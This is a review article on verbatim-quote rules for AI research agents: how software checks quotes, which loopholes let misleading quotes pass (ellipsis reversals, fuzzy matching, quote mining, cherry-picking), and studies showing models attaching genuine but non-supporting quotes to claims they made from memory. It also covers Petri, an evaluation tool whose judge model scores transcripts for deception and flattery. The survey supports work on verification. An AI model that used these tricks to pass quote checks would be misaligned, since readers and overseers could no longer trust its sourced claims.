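# Verbatim quote requirements for AI research agents: whether they reduce fabrication and how they are gamed

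## What a verbatim quote requirement can and cannot check

Under a verbatim quote requirement, an AI system that writes from sources must accompany each claim with words copied exactly from the source it cites. A program called a quote check then searches the source for those words. The rule is meant to stop the system from inventing evidence and to let readers see at once what each claim is based on.

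### Why research agents write things their sources do not contain

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Without other sources, it answers a question from what it learned in training, which researchers loosely call its memory. With retrieval, software searches for documents relevant to the question and adds their text to the model's input, so the answer can draw on them as well as on memory.

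A research agent is a language model that searches, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human help. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it has a pool of evidence, then writes its report from that pool.

AI research agents sometimes write things that are in none of their sources, partly because of how developers train and grade the underlying models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.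 They argue that the analysis also applies to models that search and retrieve, because models still tend to guess when a search doesn't find the answer.

Even when the search succeeds, a model may produce a claim from memory and then cite whichever retrieved document seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany. A model that already has this fact in memory might cite a document that confirms it, or a document about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the word "Berlin". The first citation looks perfect, even though the model didn't use the document to produce its answer.

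*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have taken it from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested this way came from memory. The four larger models put citations on 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as on claims that came from the passages. The experiment tested citations, not quotes, and all six models are small by current standards. Larger models may not do better, though, since within one model family the share of claims from memory rose from the smallest model to the largest.

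Many research agents consist of several models that pass text to one another, and the content can be distorted along the way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports mistake rates for the components of AI-Q, an open-source research agent from the chip maker Nvidia. One component copies snippets from web pages, another writes notes, and a third assembles the report. The copied snippets had a mistake rate of 3.8%, and the notes 70.8%. The rates are not quite comparable, because a snippet fails only when it has lost necessary context, while a note can also fail over a missing citation. But missing citations do not explain the gap, because 79% of the mistakes in the notes, or more than half of all note sentences in the sample, were statements that the component's own input did not support. Copying preserved the content far better than rewriting did, which is a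 point in favour of asking for quotes.

### Attribution is not truth

Researchers call the relation between a statement and the source behind it attribution. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, which it names "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the passages the system offers as its source, if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*." The definition applies to statements that a reader can understand on their own once the date is known.

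Rashkin and colleagues' running example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the statement passes because a reader can do the subtraction. So a statement may be attributable to a source that does not contain its wording. One that stays very close to the source may also fail, because Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject anything that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details.

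The definition of attribution deliberately leaves out whether the source is right. If a reliable-looking page gives the wrong year for a battle, a report that copies the year is attributable but wrong. A report can also accurately quote a medical guideline that has since gone out of date. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) found in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that GopherCite, an early system built on verbatim quotes, answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan as proof. A claim can also be correct even though the quote beside it doesn't support it.

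### The case for the rule

A quote check is attractive because it tests only whether the source contains an exact string of characters, so any two people who run the same search on the same text will get the same result. Determining whether the words establish the claim requires a support check, in which a person or a model reads the quote and the claim and judges. Rashkin and colleagues assigned five annotators to each example because some of these judgements are hard.

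Checking whether a quote appears in its source is much faster than checking whether it supports the claim. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) used a language model to extract facts about plants and animals from an encyclopedia, with a short quote for each fact. A database query searched the text for 5,427,588 quotes in about eleven minutes and found 90.12% of them. Wang checked by hand whether the quote supported the fact in 100 cases. At ten seconds a quote, checking them all would take one person some 15,000 hours. Ten seconds is optimistic for a research report, since the annotators Hirsch and colleagues hired needed about ten minutes per sentence.

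In Wang's project, another language model had written the encyclopedia text, so a quote could match it exactly and still repeat that model's mistake. Some real quotes also failed to match, either because they came from data fields that the query didn't search or because the database stored quotation marks in a different form.

A quote also directs readers to the relevant line, whereas an ordinary citation may leave them to find it in a forty-page document.

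### The links between a source and a claim

Six things must hold before a reader can rely on a cited claim:

1. The source exists.
2. The agent opened it.
3. The quoted words are in it.
4. Those words establish the claim.
5. The surrounding text does not reverse them.
6. The chosen evidence is representative of the evidence available.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. A quote check catches these because software cannot find the quote on a page that does not load. It is harder to check that the agent opened the page. A model can reproduce a famous sentence from memory, and a search of the live page will find it even if the agent never visited. Searching the agent's own log of fetched pages solves this problem, but a match shows only that the agent had the text,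 not that it based its claim on it. An agent that writes a claim first and then finds a genuine quote to cite for it will still pass.

**Presence of the words.** This is the one link that a quote check tests directly.

**Support.** *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on answering clinical questions from medical guidelines, with a verbatim quote for every claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the rest were partly supported. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quote contained only the recommendation and no starting date. Other claims changed "should" to "must", extended advice for one group of patients to all patients, or presented an association as a cause.

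Words copied exactly from a source can still mislead when they are taken out of context. This happened with earlier programs that summarised an article by copying sentences or parts of sentences from it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people read 1,600 such summaries and found that 30.3% were unfaithful to the article in some way. One summary of a story about litter on Mount Everest placed a fragment about the deaths of more than 200 climbers directly before the words "to clean up the trash", which implied that they died collecting rubbish rather than trying to reach the summit. The 30.3% does not predict the rate for research agents, because those programs joined fragments with little grasp of meaning. The 3.8% for AI-Q's snippets suggests that single passages from current systems fare much better, though they can mislead in the same way.

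A verbatim quote requirement cannot check whether a study's result is representative. A quote from the study can be genuine, relevant and fair to its context even if five later studies failed to repeat the result, and the quoted document will not show this.

Rashkin and colleagues define attribution to include support and context as well as the presence of a source. Their test is broader than a quote check, but even it doesn't assess whether the passages are representative, because it examines only those the system selected.

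Two further problems concern the report as a whole. The first is citation padding, which means adding unnecessary citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, an answer about how long a character in a novel is in a coma cites several documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer itself, "three months". The second problem is that no short quote can support some sound claims. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations. An agent under a strict rule must drop such a claim or attach a quote that does not prove it.

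### One claim, six quotations

Suppose an agent has found this invented passage in a town library's annual report:

> The library stopped charging late fines in January 2024, and loans rose by 12% over the following twelve months. Members returned as many books on time as before, so the records do not support some councillors' argument that ending fines emptied the shelves.

The agent claims, "Loans rose by 12% in the year after the library ended late fines." Quote mining uses real words to suggest something that the source denies. It needs a different claim, so the table uses "Ending late fines emptied the library's shelves." For cherry-picking, suppose the agent has also read a second invented source, an auditor's letter: "The library counted renewals as new loans in 2024. On the old method, loans did not rise."

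| Case | Words offered as a quote | What is wrong | Does a quote check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good quote | "The library stopped charging late fines in January 2024. Over the following twelve months, loans rose by 12%." | Nothing, if the annual report is the only evidence | Nothing to catch |
| Fabricated quote | "Readers came back once the fines had gone, and lending grew by 12%." | The report contains no such sentence | Yes |
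| Altered quote | "The library stopped charging late fines and loans rose by 12%." | The agent has joined two sentences and dropped the dates | Yes, if the check is strict |
| Partial support | "loans rose by 12%" | The words establish the rise, but neither the period nor the end of fines | No |
| Quote mining | "ending fines emptied the shelves" | The report attributes this view to some councillors and then rejects it | No |
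| Cherry-picking | The same words as the good quote | The agent has left out the auditor's letter | No |

The fabricated quote accompanies a claim that the annual report fully supports. A quote check would rightly reject the quote, because a reader who trusted it would think a made-up sentence was real. However, rejecting the quote does not show that the claim is false.

Whether a check catches an altered quote depends on how much difference the software tolerates. Zhang and Chen's team, for instance, accepted quotes with small formatting differences or an ellipsis in the middle. If the agent had put an ellipsis where it dropped the dates, a check that allows ellipses could have passed the quote.

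A support check would catch the partial quote. It might well miss the mined one, because a judge who sees only the claim and the quoted words will find that they agree. To catch it, the judge has to read the next sentence of the report. No test that looks only at the claim, the quote and the annual report can detect cherry-picking, because the claim and the quote are identical to those in the good case.

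### Removing errors or moving them

A quote check will stop most fabricated quotes from reaching a reader. When a quote fails the check, the agent might go back to the source, find that it does not support the claim, and drop or correct the claim. It might equally keep the claim and look for a real sentence in the source that seems close enough.

Research on numbers gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced by hand 256 numbers reported in scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Software that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. The agents were not working under a quote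 rule, so the study cannot show that checking for presence leads agents to make other kinds of errors. It does show that most of the errors in those papers were already of a kind that such a check lets through.

Both kinds of behaviour would raise the share of genuine quotes, so a rise doesn't show which one is occurring. The evidence has to show whether a verbatim quote requirement reduces the number of unsupported and misleading claims in a report or moves the errors to links that are harder to check.

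## How software enforces and checks quotes

A developer can enforce a verbatim quote requirement loosely or strictly. In the loosest design, the developer instructs the model to copy exactly, and software then searches the sources for the quotes. In the strictest, the answer consists entirely of passages from the sources. Stricter designs prevent more kinds of misquotation, but none can determine whether a quote supports the claim.

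### Asking for quotes and searching for them

Under the loosest design, a program checks each quote once the model has finished writing:

1. Normalise the quote and the source in the same way, so that typography does not matter. Typical changes are lower case throughout, straight quotation marks for curly ones, one kind of dash and single spaces.
2. Search the normalised source for the normalised quote as one unbroken run of characters.
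3. Pass the quote if the run occurs, and fail it otherwise.

A quote *q* passes against a source *s* when *N(q)* is a substring of *N(s)*, where *N* is the normalisation. The more differences *N* removes, the less strict the check is.

*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of whether a quote matches its source. The researchers asked models to identify the mouse strains or cell lines used in genomics experiments, and required verbatim quotes from the database record or the published paper. They checked the quotes for a sample of 500 experiments. The strict test ignored only capitalisation and extra spaces, while the normalised test also ignored every character that was not a letter or a digit.

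All four models that Rogic and colleagues checked scored above 98% on the normalised test, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Haiku were notably worse at exact copying. Rogic and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to summarise, but summaries can make up less than 2% of any model's quotes, because a summary uses different letters from the source and would fail both tests. Any larger gap between the two tests must come from punctuation and symbols.

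The annotations were much less reliable than the quotes. GPT-4o got every strain right in 77% of the full set of 6,013 mouse experiments. In one case it gave the strain as FVB/NJ when the text had only FVB, but the quote beside the answer contained the correct name, so a curator could fix the mistake quickly. Omissions are harder to fix this way because a strain that the model leaves out has no quote to check. GPT-4o had missed at least one strain in 1,286 of the 1,377 experiments where its answers differed from the corrected annotations.

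Instructions alone do not guarantee exact copying. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a paper on locating quotes from official records in speech recordings, warns that even strong models may turn "will not" into "won't" or change the punctuation when asked for verbatim text. Newer models can do better. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to back every claim about an interview transcript with a verbatim quote. Software found no violations in either of two audits, one covering 453 wrong predictions and the other 782 participant-question pairs. However, a single transcript is easier to copy from than the dozens of web pages a research agent may collect.

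Developers must also decide what the software does when a quote fails to match. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a paper's contributions are new by comparing it with earlier papers. If the model concludes that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but the software cannot verify the supporting quote, the system automatically changes the verdict to "cannot refute". This prevents an invented quote from defeating a claim of novelty, but it also means that a badly copied quote can make old work look new.

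A strict match against the right text makes fabricated quotes impossible, but the model can still attach an irrelevant quote or none at all.

### What looser matching lets through

Strict matching rejects many genuine quotes because web pages and PDFs are full of stray line breaks, footnote markers and odd symbols. Developers therefore loosen the matching rules, but each rule that ignores a harmless difference can also hide a change of meaning, as these invented examples show.

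| Relaxation | Harmless difference | Change of meaning that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore capital letters | "The trial" for "the trial" | "aids" for "AIDS" |
| Keep only letters and digits | A hyphen for a dash | "15 mg" for "1.5 mg", or "p > 0.05" for "p < 0.05" |
| Skip text in square brackets | "[W]here" for "where" | An added "[not]" |
| Accept a quote if most words match | "won't" for "will not" | "did reduce pain" for "did not reduce pain" |
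| Accept an ellipsis | A dropped aside | A dropped "not" |

An exact search can still accept a misquote if it ignores where words begin. For example, a plain substring search will pass the quote "effective in adults" if the source contains "ineffective in adults". Requiring a match to start and end at word boundaries prevents this.

Very short quotes can match by accident, and some products don't check them. Eve's legal AI product skips quotes of fewer than 20 characters, according to its *Quote Verification* documentation. In the library example, "loans rose by 12%" has 17 characters, so the product would not check it even if the percentage were invented.

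Approximate matching accepts quotes whose wording differs from the source. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, verified quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments of each one. If one matching fragment is enough, the rest of the quote can be invented. *OpenNovelty* compares word by word and counts a portion of a quote as matched when at least 60% of its words agree, so a ten-word sentence can lose its "not" and still easily count as matched.

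*Quote Verification Approach*, the documentation of a tool for qualitative researchers, describes how the tool checks quotes by combining two scores. One measures shared words, and the other measures similarity of meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. The tool labels a quote verbatim if both scores are high, a likely paraphrase if only the meaning score is high, and a hallucination if both are low. According to the documentation, the tool cannot definitively separate paraphrases from hallucinations, and a person should review the doubtful cases.

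### The ellipsis

Software needs to handle ellipses separately, because a check that rejects them will reject legitimate quotes. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of test questions on Canadian law, the model that supplied the citations often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the subparagraphs between. Lawyers quote statutes the same way. A plain substring search would have labelled these quotes as fabricated, so the check in *GRACE* has a separate category for "assembled" quotes, whose fragments all occur in the same act.

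Zhang and colleagues set a stricter rule for their clinical study. Their software splits the quote at the ellipsis and ignores fragments shorter than ten characters. The quote passes if at least two fragments remain and they appear in the source in the same order.

The passage from the library's annual report shows what such a rule lets through. The report says that "the records do not support some councillors' argument that ending fines emptied the shelves". Consider this quote:

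> "the records … support some councillors' argument that ending fines emptied the shelves"

Both fragments are genuine, in order and longer than ten characters, so the quote passes with its meaning reversed. "The library … never … stopped charging late fines" would also pass, because the software does not check short fragments and "never" has only five characters. These cases follow from the rule as written, and do not show that any model in the study exploited it.

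Limiting the distance between a quote's fragments prevents some distortions, such as joining a sentence on page 2 to half a sentence on page 90. *OpenNovelty* treats matched portions as close together if no more than 300 words or punctuation marks separate them. But the whole library passage is only 43 words long, and no useful limit can catch the omission of "do not", because it leaves a gap of only two words.

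*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, follows the legal convention for marking changes to a quote. Its instructions state that an ellipsis permits only omission and that every visible word outside brackets must appear in the court's opinion. This rule would catch the invented "never" but not the missing "do not". A better safeguard is to put the omitted words back. The tool in *Quote Verification Approach* finds the opening and closing fragments separately, then reconstructs the full span between them. Using that span in place of the shortened quote, for the reader or the support check, makes the missing "do not" visible again.

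### Training and constraining the model

Developers can also change how the model writes. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce wording from Wikipedia from memory, with no source in front of them. They call the method Quote-Tuning, and measured copying with a score called QUIP:

QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia) ÷ (all 25-character strings in the answer)

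The model generated several answers to each question, software ranked them by QUIP, and training pushed the model towards the higher-scoring answer in pairs of similar length. On questions that people had typed into Google, the score of Meta's Llama 2 7B model rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Prompting the model for information attributable to Wikipedia raised the score only to 36.2%. Training also changed the model's answer about who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards from LeBron James to Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, which is correct.

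However, 25 characters is only four or five words, so an answer can score well by stringing together common phrases from unrelated articles. The lookup tool checks only whether a string occurs in Wikipedia, not where. Quote-Tuning makes copied wording more common without ruling out any kind of error or giving the reader a source to open.

In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to write a claim, then a document's title, then a quote, with special markers around each part. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates. Once GopherCite had opened a quote, software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from the document. This hard constraint let the model choose where a quote began and ended, but not change its words. Without the constraint, about 75%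 of its quotes were exact copies.

Genuine quotes did not ensure that answers were well supported. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported all of it. On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, a model given only a few examples in its prompt and constrained to quote verbatim passed both tests 20.7% of the time. The same underlying model passed 42.1% of the time when it wrote only the answer and software attached the passage with the most similar wording. The comparison is imperfect because the software also chose among eight attempts.

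The large improvement came from choosing among many answers. Menick and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared. GopherCite then wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. On 115 factual questions, the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported rose from 50.4% for a first attempt to 80.0% for the picked answer. Answers and evidence selected by human annotators scored 83.5%. On 121 of the forum questions, the best version of GopherCite reached 67%.

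GopherCite also replied "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold. Declining just under a third of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the forum questions. A verbatim quote requirement may work better when the model can decline, because a model that must always answer will sometimes have to attach a quote that doesn't fit.

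GopherCite chose its quotes after its claims. Menick and colleagues write the probability of the whole output as

P(answer, quote | question, sources) = P(answer | question, sources) × P(quote | answer, question, sources)

The last term means that the model wrote its answer first and then looked for a quote to match it. The model had access to the sources throughout, but the method does not guarantee that the answer came from them, as Menick and colleagues state.

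Menick and colleagues warned that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They also found no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, because a quote can support a false answer. They suggested that debate between models might help expose misleading quotes.

### Letting software copy the words

Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* (2024) proposes that the model only choose a passage and that ordinary software fetch the words from a database, so the model cannot miscopy them. The answer shows the fetched text on a blue background to distinguish it from the model's own writing. Yeung notes that the model may still choose the wrong passage. Willison, in *Deterministic Quoting*, adds that the model's own text around the quote can still contain invented details.

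Anthropic added a similar mechanism to its API in January 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Citations*, the software first divides each document into sentences. The model writes its answer with pointers to these sentences, and the software replaces each pointer with the text it points to and that text's location, which is a character range in a plain text file or a page range in a PDF.

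Quoting whole sentences also prevents some misleading excerpts. The model cannot quote only "ending fines emptied the shelves" from the library report, because the pointer brings in the whole sentence, including "the records do not support". It also cannot drop a "not" from the middle. The quote can still omit a correction in the next sentence, and developers who divide the text themselves can make the units smaller than a sentence.

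In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) tried the feature on an essay about the AI industry. The model wrote that 18 organisations had models ranking higher than the original GPT-4. It copied the supporting passage exactly, but that passage was about rankings on the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard, which the model's claim did not mention, so the claim was slightly broader than its evidence.

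The guarantee covers only the quotes that appear. Anthropic warns developers that asking for only structured data may produce few or no citations. A developer who asks for a list of facts from a document may not get a citation for each one. The software also cannot cite scanned PDFs that have no extractable text.

There is little evidence that the feature improves answers. Anthropic (2025) reports that in internal evaluations it increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives. The same announcement quotes the chief executive of Endex, a customer that makes financial software, who said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. No method was published for the Endex figures. The first combines invented sources with formatting faults, and the second does not measure whether the additional references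 supported the claims they were cited for.

Software can also take part of the claim from the quote. In MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a model finds the numerical answer in another model's response and must quote the sentence that contains it. Software then finds that sentence in the response and reads the digits from there, so a number that the response never contained cannot enter the results. A related check for research agents could require every number in a claim to appear in its quote. It would have flagged the clinical answer about aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", whose quote gave no starting date. It would also reject claims that rely on correct arithmetic, such as George Harrison's age calculated from his date of birth.

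### Answers made only of extracts

The strictest design removes the model's own sentences from the answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applies a system called VerbatimRAG to the ACL Anthology, a library of more than 120,000 papers on computational linguistics. A search finds sections of papers that may answer a query, a model marks the relevant words in each, and the user receives only those words.

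Recski and colleagues compared the words the model marked with those human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the model's marked words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' marked words that the model also marked. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Model that marks the words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
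| Small model trained for the task | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, a general language model | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt that encourages longer extracts | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

Even the best model missed more than half of the words the annotators marked as relevant, and about a third of the text it returned was unmarked. The general models tended to return something even when a section contained no answer. Of the 100 test sections, 53 contained nothing relevant, but Mistral Small with the longer-extract prompt returned nothing for only 35. The small model returned nothing for 60.

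One query asked for the number of downsampled training examples in research on hate speech detection. One section gave many figures about a dataset but never mentioned downsampling, and four of the models extracted text from it anyway. The paper's title calls the method "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that the extracted words are not invented, but a user could still mistake a genuine figure for the answer to a question it does not address.

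The scores come from only 20 computer-generated queries. Some of the paper's authors did the annotation, and the difficulty of the task limited how well they could measure their agreement with one another. Much of the apparent error may be reasonable disagreement about which words count as relevant.

When the small model marks two passages no more than 20 characters apart, the software joins them and keeps the text between them. This helps prevent misleading cuts by restoring, for example, a "not" that the model skipped. The extracts match the converted text exactly, but they can differ from the original PDF because the conversion replaces figures and some formulas with placeholders. A system that only extracts also cannot state a conclusion that follows from two papers together, which is much of what people want from a research agent.

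### How support checks work

The two main ways to automate a support check are an entailment model and an LLM judge. An entailment model is usually a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. It estimates the probability that the first text establishes the second, and the developer chooses a threshold for passing. An LLM judge is a general language model given written grading instructions. In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues used three judges from different developers (DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI) and also compared judges with people.

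The result depends on what text the judge is given. GopherCite's reward model received only the question, the answer and the quote, so it could not detect a quote taken out of context. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) instead retrieves the cited page and has the judge compare the claim with its content. This can expose a misleading extract, but it tests the citation rather than the quote, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page passes even when the quoted sentence is irrelevant. A thorough check would test whether the quote alone establishes the claim, and then whether the surrounding text changes the quote's meaning.

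Judge models also tend to favour output from their own model family, so the interview study used a judge from a different family than the model it graded. In one of the study's two audits, the judge had to find and quote evidence in the transcript before it received any answer or prediction, so it could not choose quotes to fit either one. Few research agents work in this order, although it would make cherry-picking harder.

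LLM judges have particular trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this "omission blindness" and studies it in AI-written notes of medical consultations. For each consultation, a model lists the facts that a good note must contain, with a quote from the transcript as evidence for each. Three separate checks then test the list. One looks for facts the transcript doesn't support, one for important facts, such as an allergy, that are missing from the list, and one for outside information and for quotes that are absent or don't support the fact. A judge can then look for each listed fact in the note instead of having to notice gaps unaided.

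Raters rejected between a fifth and a third of the answers that GopherCite's reward model picked, which gives a rough idea of how often an automated support check errs. Some of these rejections may not reflect errors by the reward model, because every candidate answer may have been bad.

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are supported, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 unsupported claims and miss the other 10. It will also flag 90 supported claims, so half of its warnings will be false alarms.

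More unsupported claims will pass the check if the agent can rewrite a rejected claim and try again. If an unsupported claim has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five attempts. The study of medical notes limits this effect by allowing only one revision.

### Petri's judge and its highlights

AI developers also use quotes to keep judge models accurate. Petri is a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for finding harmful or unwanted behaviour in language models. According to Anthropic, a researcher briefly describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception and flattery. Anthropic has used Petri when assessing every Claude model since Claude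 Sonnet 4.5, so a judge that invented details could distort a safety evaluation.

The judge must cite evidence for its scores. Anthropic's *Scorer* documentation lists its output as scores from 1 to 10, a summary, a justification and citations that quote the transcript. Meridian Labs now develops the tool with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. In the current version, every message in the transcript is numbered, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* states that the judge's justifications cite a message number for each claim. A message number is easy to follow but less precise than a quote when the message is long.

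HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier* says the judge first extracts highlights and citations from the transcript, then writes its analysis from them. This reverses GopherCite's order, in which the claim came before the quote, and gives the judge less opportunity to search for evidence that fits a verdict. The judge can still be selective about which moments it extracts.

HackerNoon's article asserts that the extraction step substantially reduces invented details, but gives no measurement with the claim. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had three judge models score every transcript, but the experiment tested whether more realistic scenarios made models less likely to notice they were being tested, and did not compare judges with and without the extraction step. That comparison would take fairly little compute, because Petri can score saved transcripts again without repeating the conversations.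 A researcher could run the same judge on the same transcripts with and without the step, and count the details in its summaries that never occurred.

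## Controlled comparisons with and without a quote requirement

The most direct test of a quote requirement is to give a model the same text and question twice, once with the requirement and once without. Few researchers have done this, and nearly all of them used short tasks in which the model already had the source. Having the source matters. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that extra prompt constraints worsened citation hallucination in four models that had no source.

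### Trial abstracts with and without quotes

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials from six leading medical journals. The models had to say whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (which has spread to other parts of the body), both or neither, or answer "unclear". In one condition the models returned only this label, and in the other they also returned a supporting quote from the abstract. The researchers ran every abstract three times in each condition, each time as a separate request. Quotes had to match the abstract exactly, apart from spacing, to pass the check.

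| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, label and quote | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| "Unclear", label only | 13.8% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| "Unclear", label and quote | 15.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Returned quotes that passed the quote check | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Answers with a quote judged to support the label | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

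Accuracy is measured on the majority answer over three runs. It appears to count "unclear" answers as wrong, which is why GPT-5.2 looks no better than Claude. Among answers with a genuine quote, GPT-5.2 was right about 92% of the time and Claude about 78%. The last row gives ranges because all three models judged every quote.

Requiring quotes did not make any model more accurate on this measure. The small falls for GPT-5.2 and Gemini could easily be chance, but Claude's net loss of 12 trials out of 200 probably is not (p = 0.009). Claude's fall may not be purely a loss of quality. Most remaining errors concerned trials that admitted both groups of patients, which the models tended to label as metastatic only. Windisch and colleagues had used the full papers to help settle the correct labels, and some abstracts mentioned only the metastatic patients, so a model that kept strictly to the abstract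 would get those trials wrong. The quote requirement may have made Claude keep more strictly to the abstract, but the study did not test this.

With the quote requirement, "unclear" answers rose by only about two percentage points in each model, even though the judges rejected between 21% and 52% of the quotes. If the requirement stopped models from giving answers they could not support, the increase should have been much larger. In most cases where a model had no good evidence, it gave a label anyway and attached a genuine sentence that did not establish it.

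The judge models may have rejected too many quotes. They were given only the label and the quote, and no clinician checked their verdicts. A label such as "localised" also implies that the trial excluded metastatic patients, which one short quote can seldom prove. But bias against other models' output does not explain the rejections, since GPT-5.2 rejected 26% of its own quotes, Claude 27% and Gemini 41%.

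Whether a quote supports a claim also depends on how much evidence the claim needs. *Interaction-finder* describes a system that searches biomedical papers for associations, such as genes linked to a disease, and discards any quote that it cannot find in the source. The system located 98% of about 200,000 quotes. In a manual check of one association for each of 60 topics, the cited passage supported 54 of them. One sentence can establish that a paper links a gene to a disease more easily than it can establish who was eligible for a trial. *Interaction-finder* had no comparison condition without quotes.

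Gemini was the most accurate of the three models Windisch and colleagues tested, but its quotes were the least likely to support its labels. It also tended to pick different quotes on different runs while giving the same label, so its labels evidently did not depend on the particular sentence it quoted.

Windisch and colleagues also tested whether quotes could help identify reliable answers. Keeping only answers with genuine quotes made almost no difference. Claude's F1 score, averaged over the four labels, was 0.777 before filtering and 0.774 after. Keeping only answers whose quotes a judge accepted raised Claude's score to between 0.856 and 0.917, but discarded roughly three in ten answers. For Gemini, the same filter discarded 41% to 52% of answers and barely changed the score.

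The wording of the instruction may matter too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested a new prompt on models that check legal citations rather than write them. The prompt told the models to look for the quoted words in the cited text and to ask whether that text supported the claim. Recall on the hard cases rose by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points. But GPT-5 gained 14.1 points on cases with quotes and 10.5 on cases without them, so most of the benefit must have come from the other instructions.

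### Finding the evidence and understanding it

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) reports a similar comparison on two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the relevant evidence. Asking for quotes before the answer changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +2.1 percentage points on reading comprehension, scientific claims and personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Accuracy rose on the other two datasets, which had longer documents, by 7.9 points for GPT-4 and 6.4 for Gemini on the results of medical trials, and by 5.0 and 3.2 points respectively on health questions.

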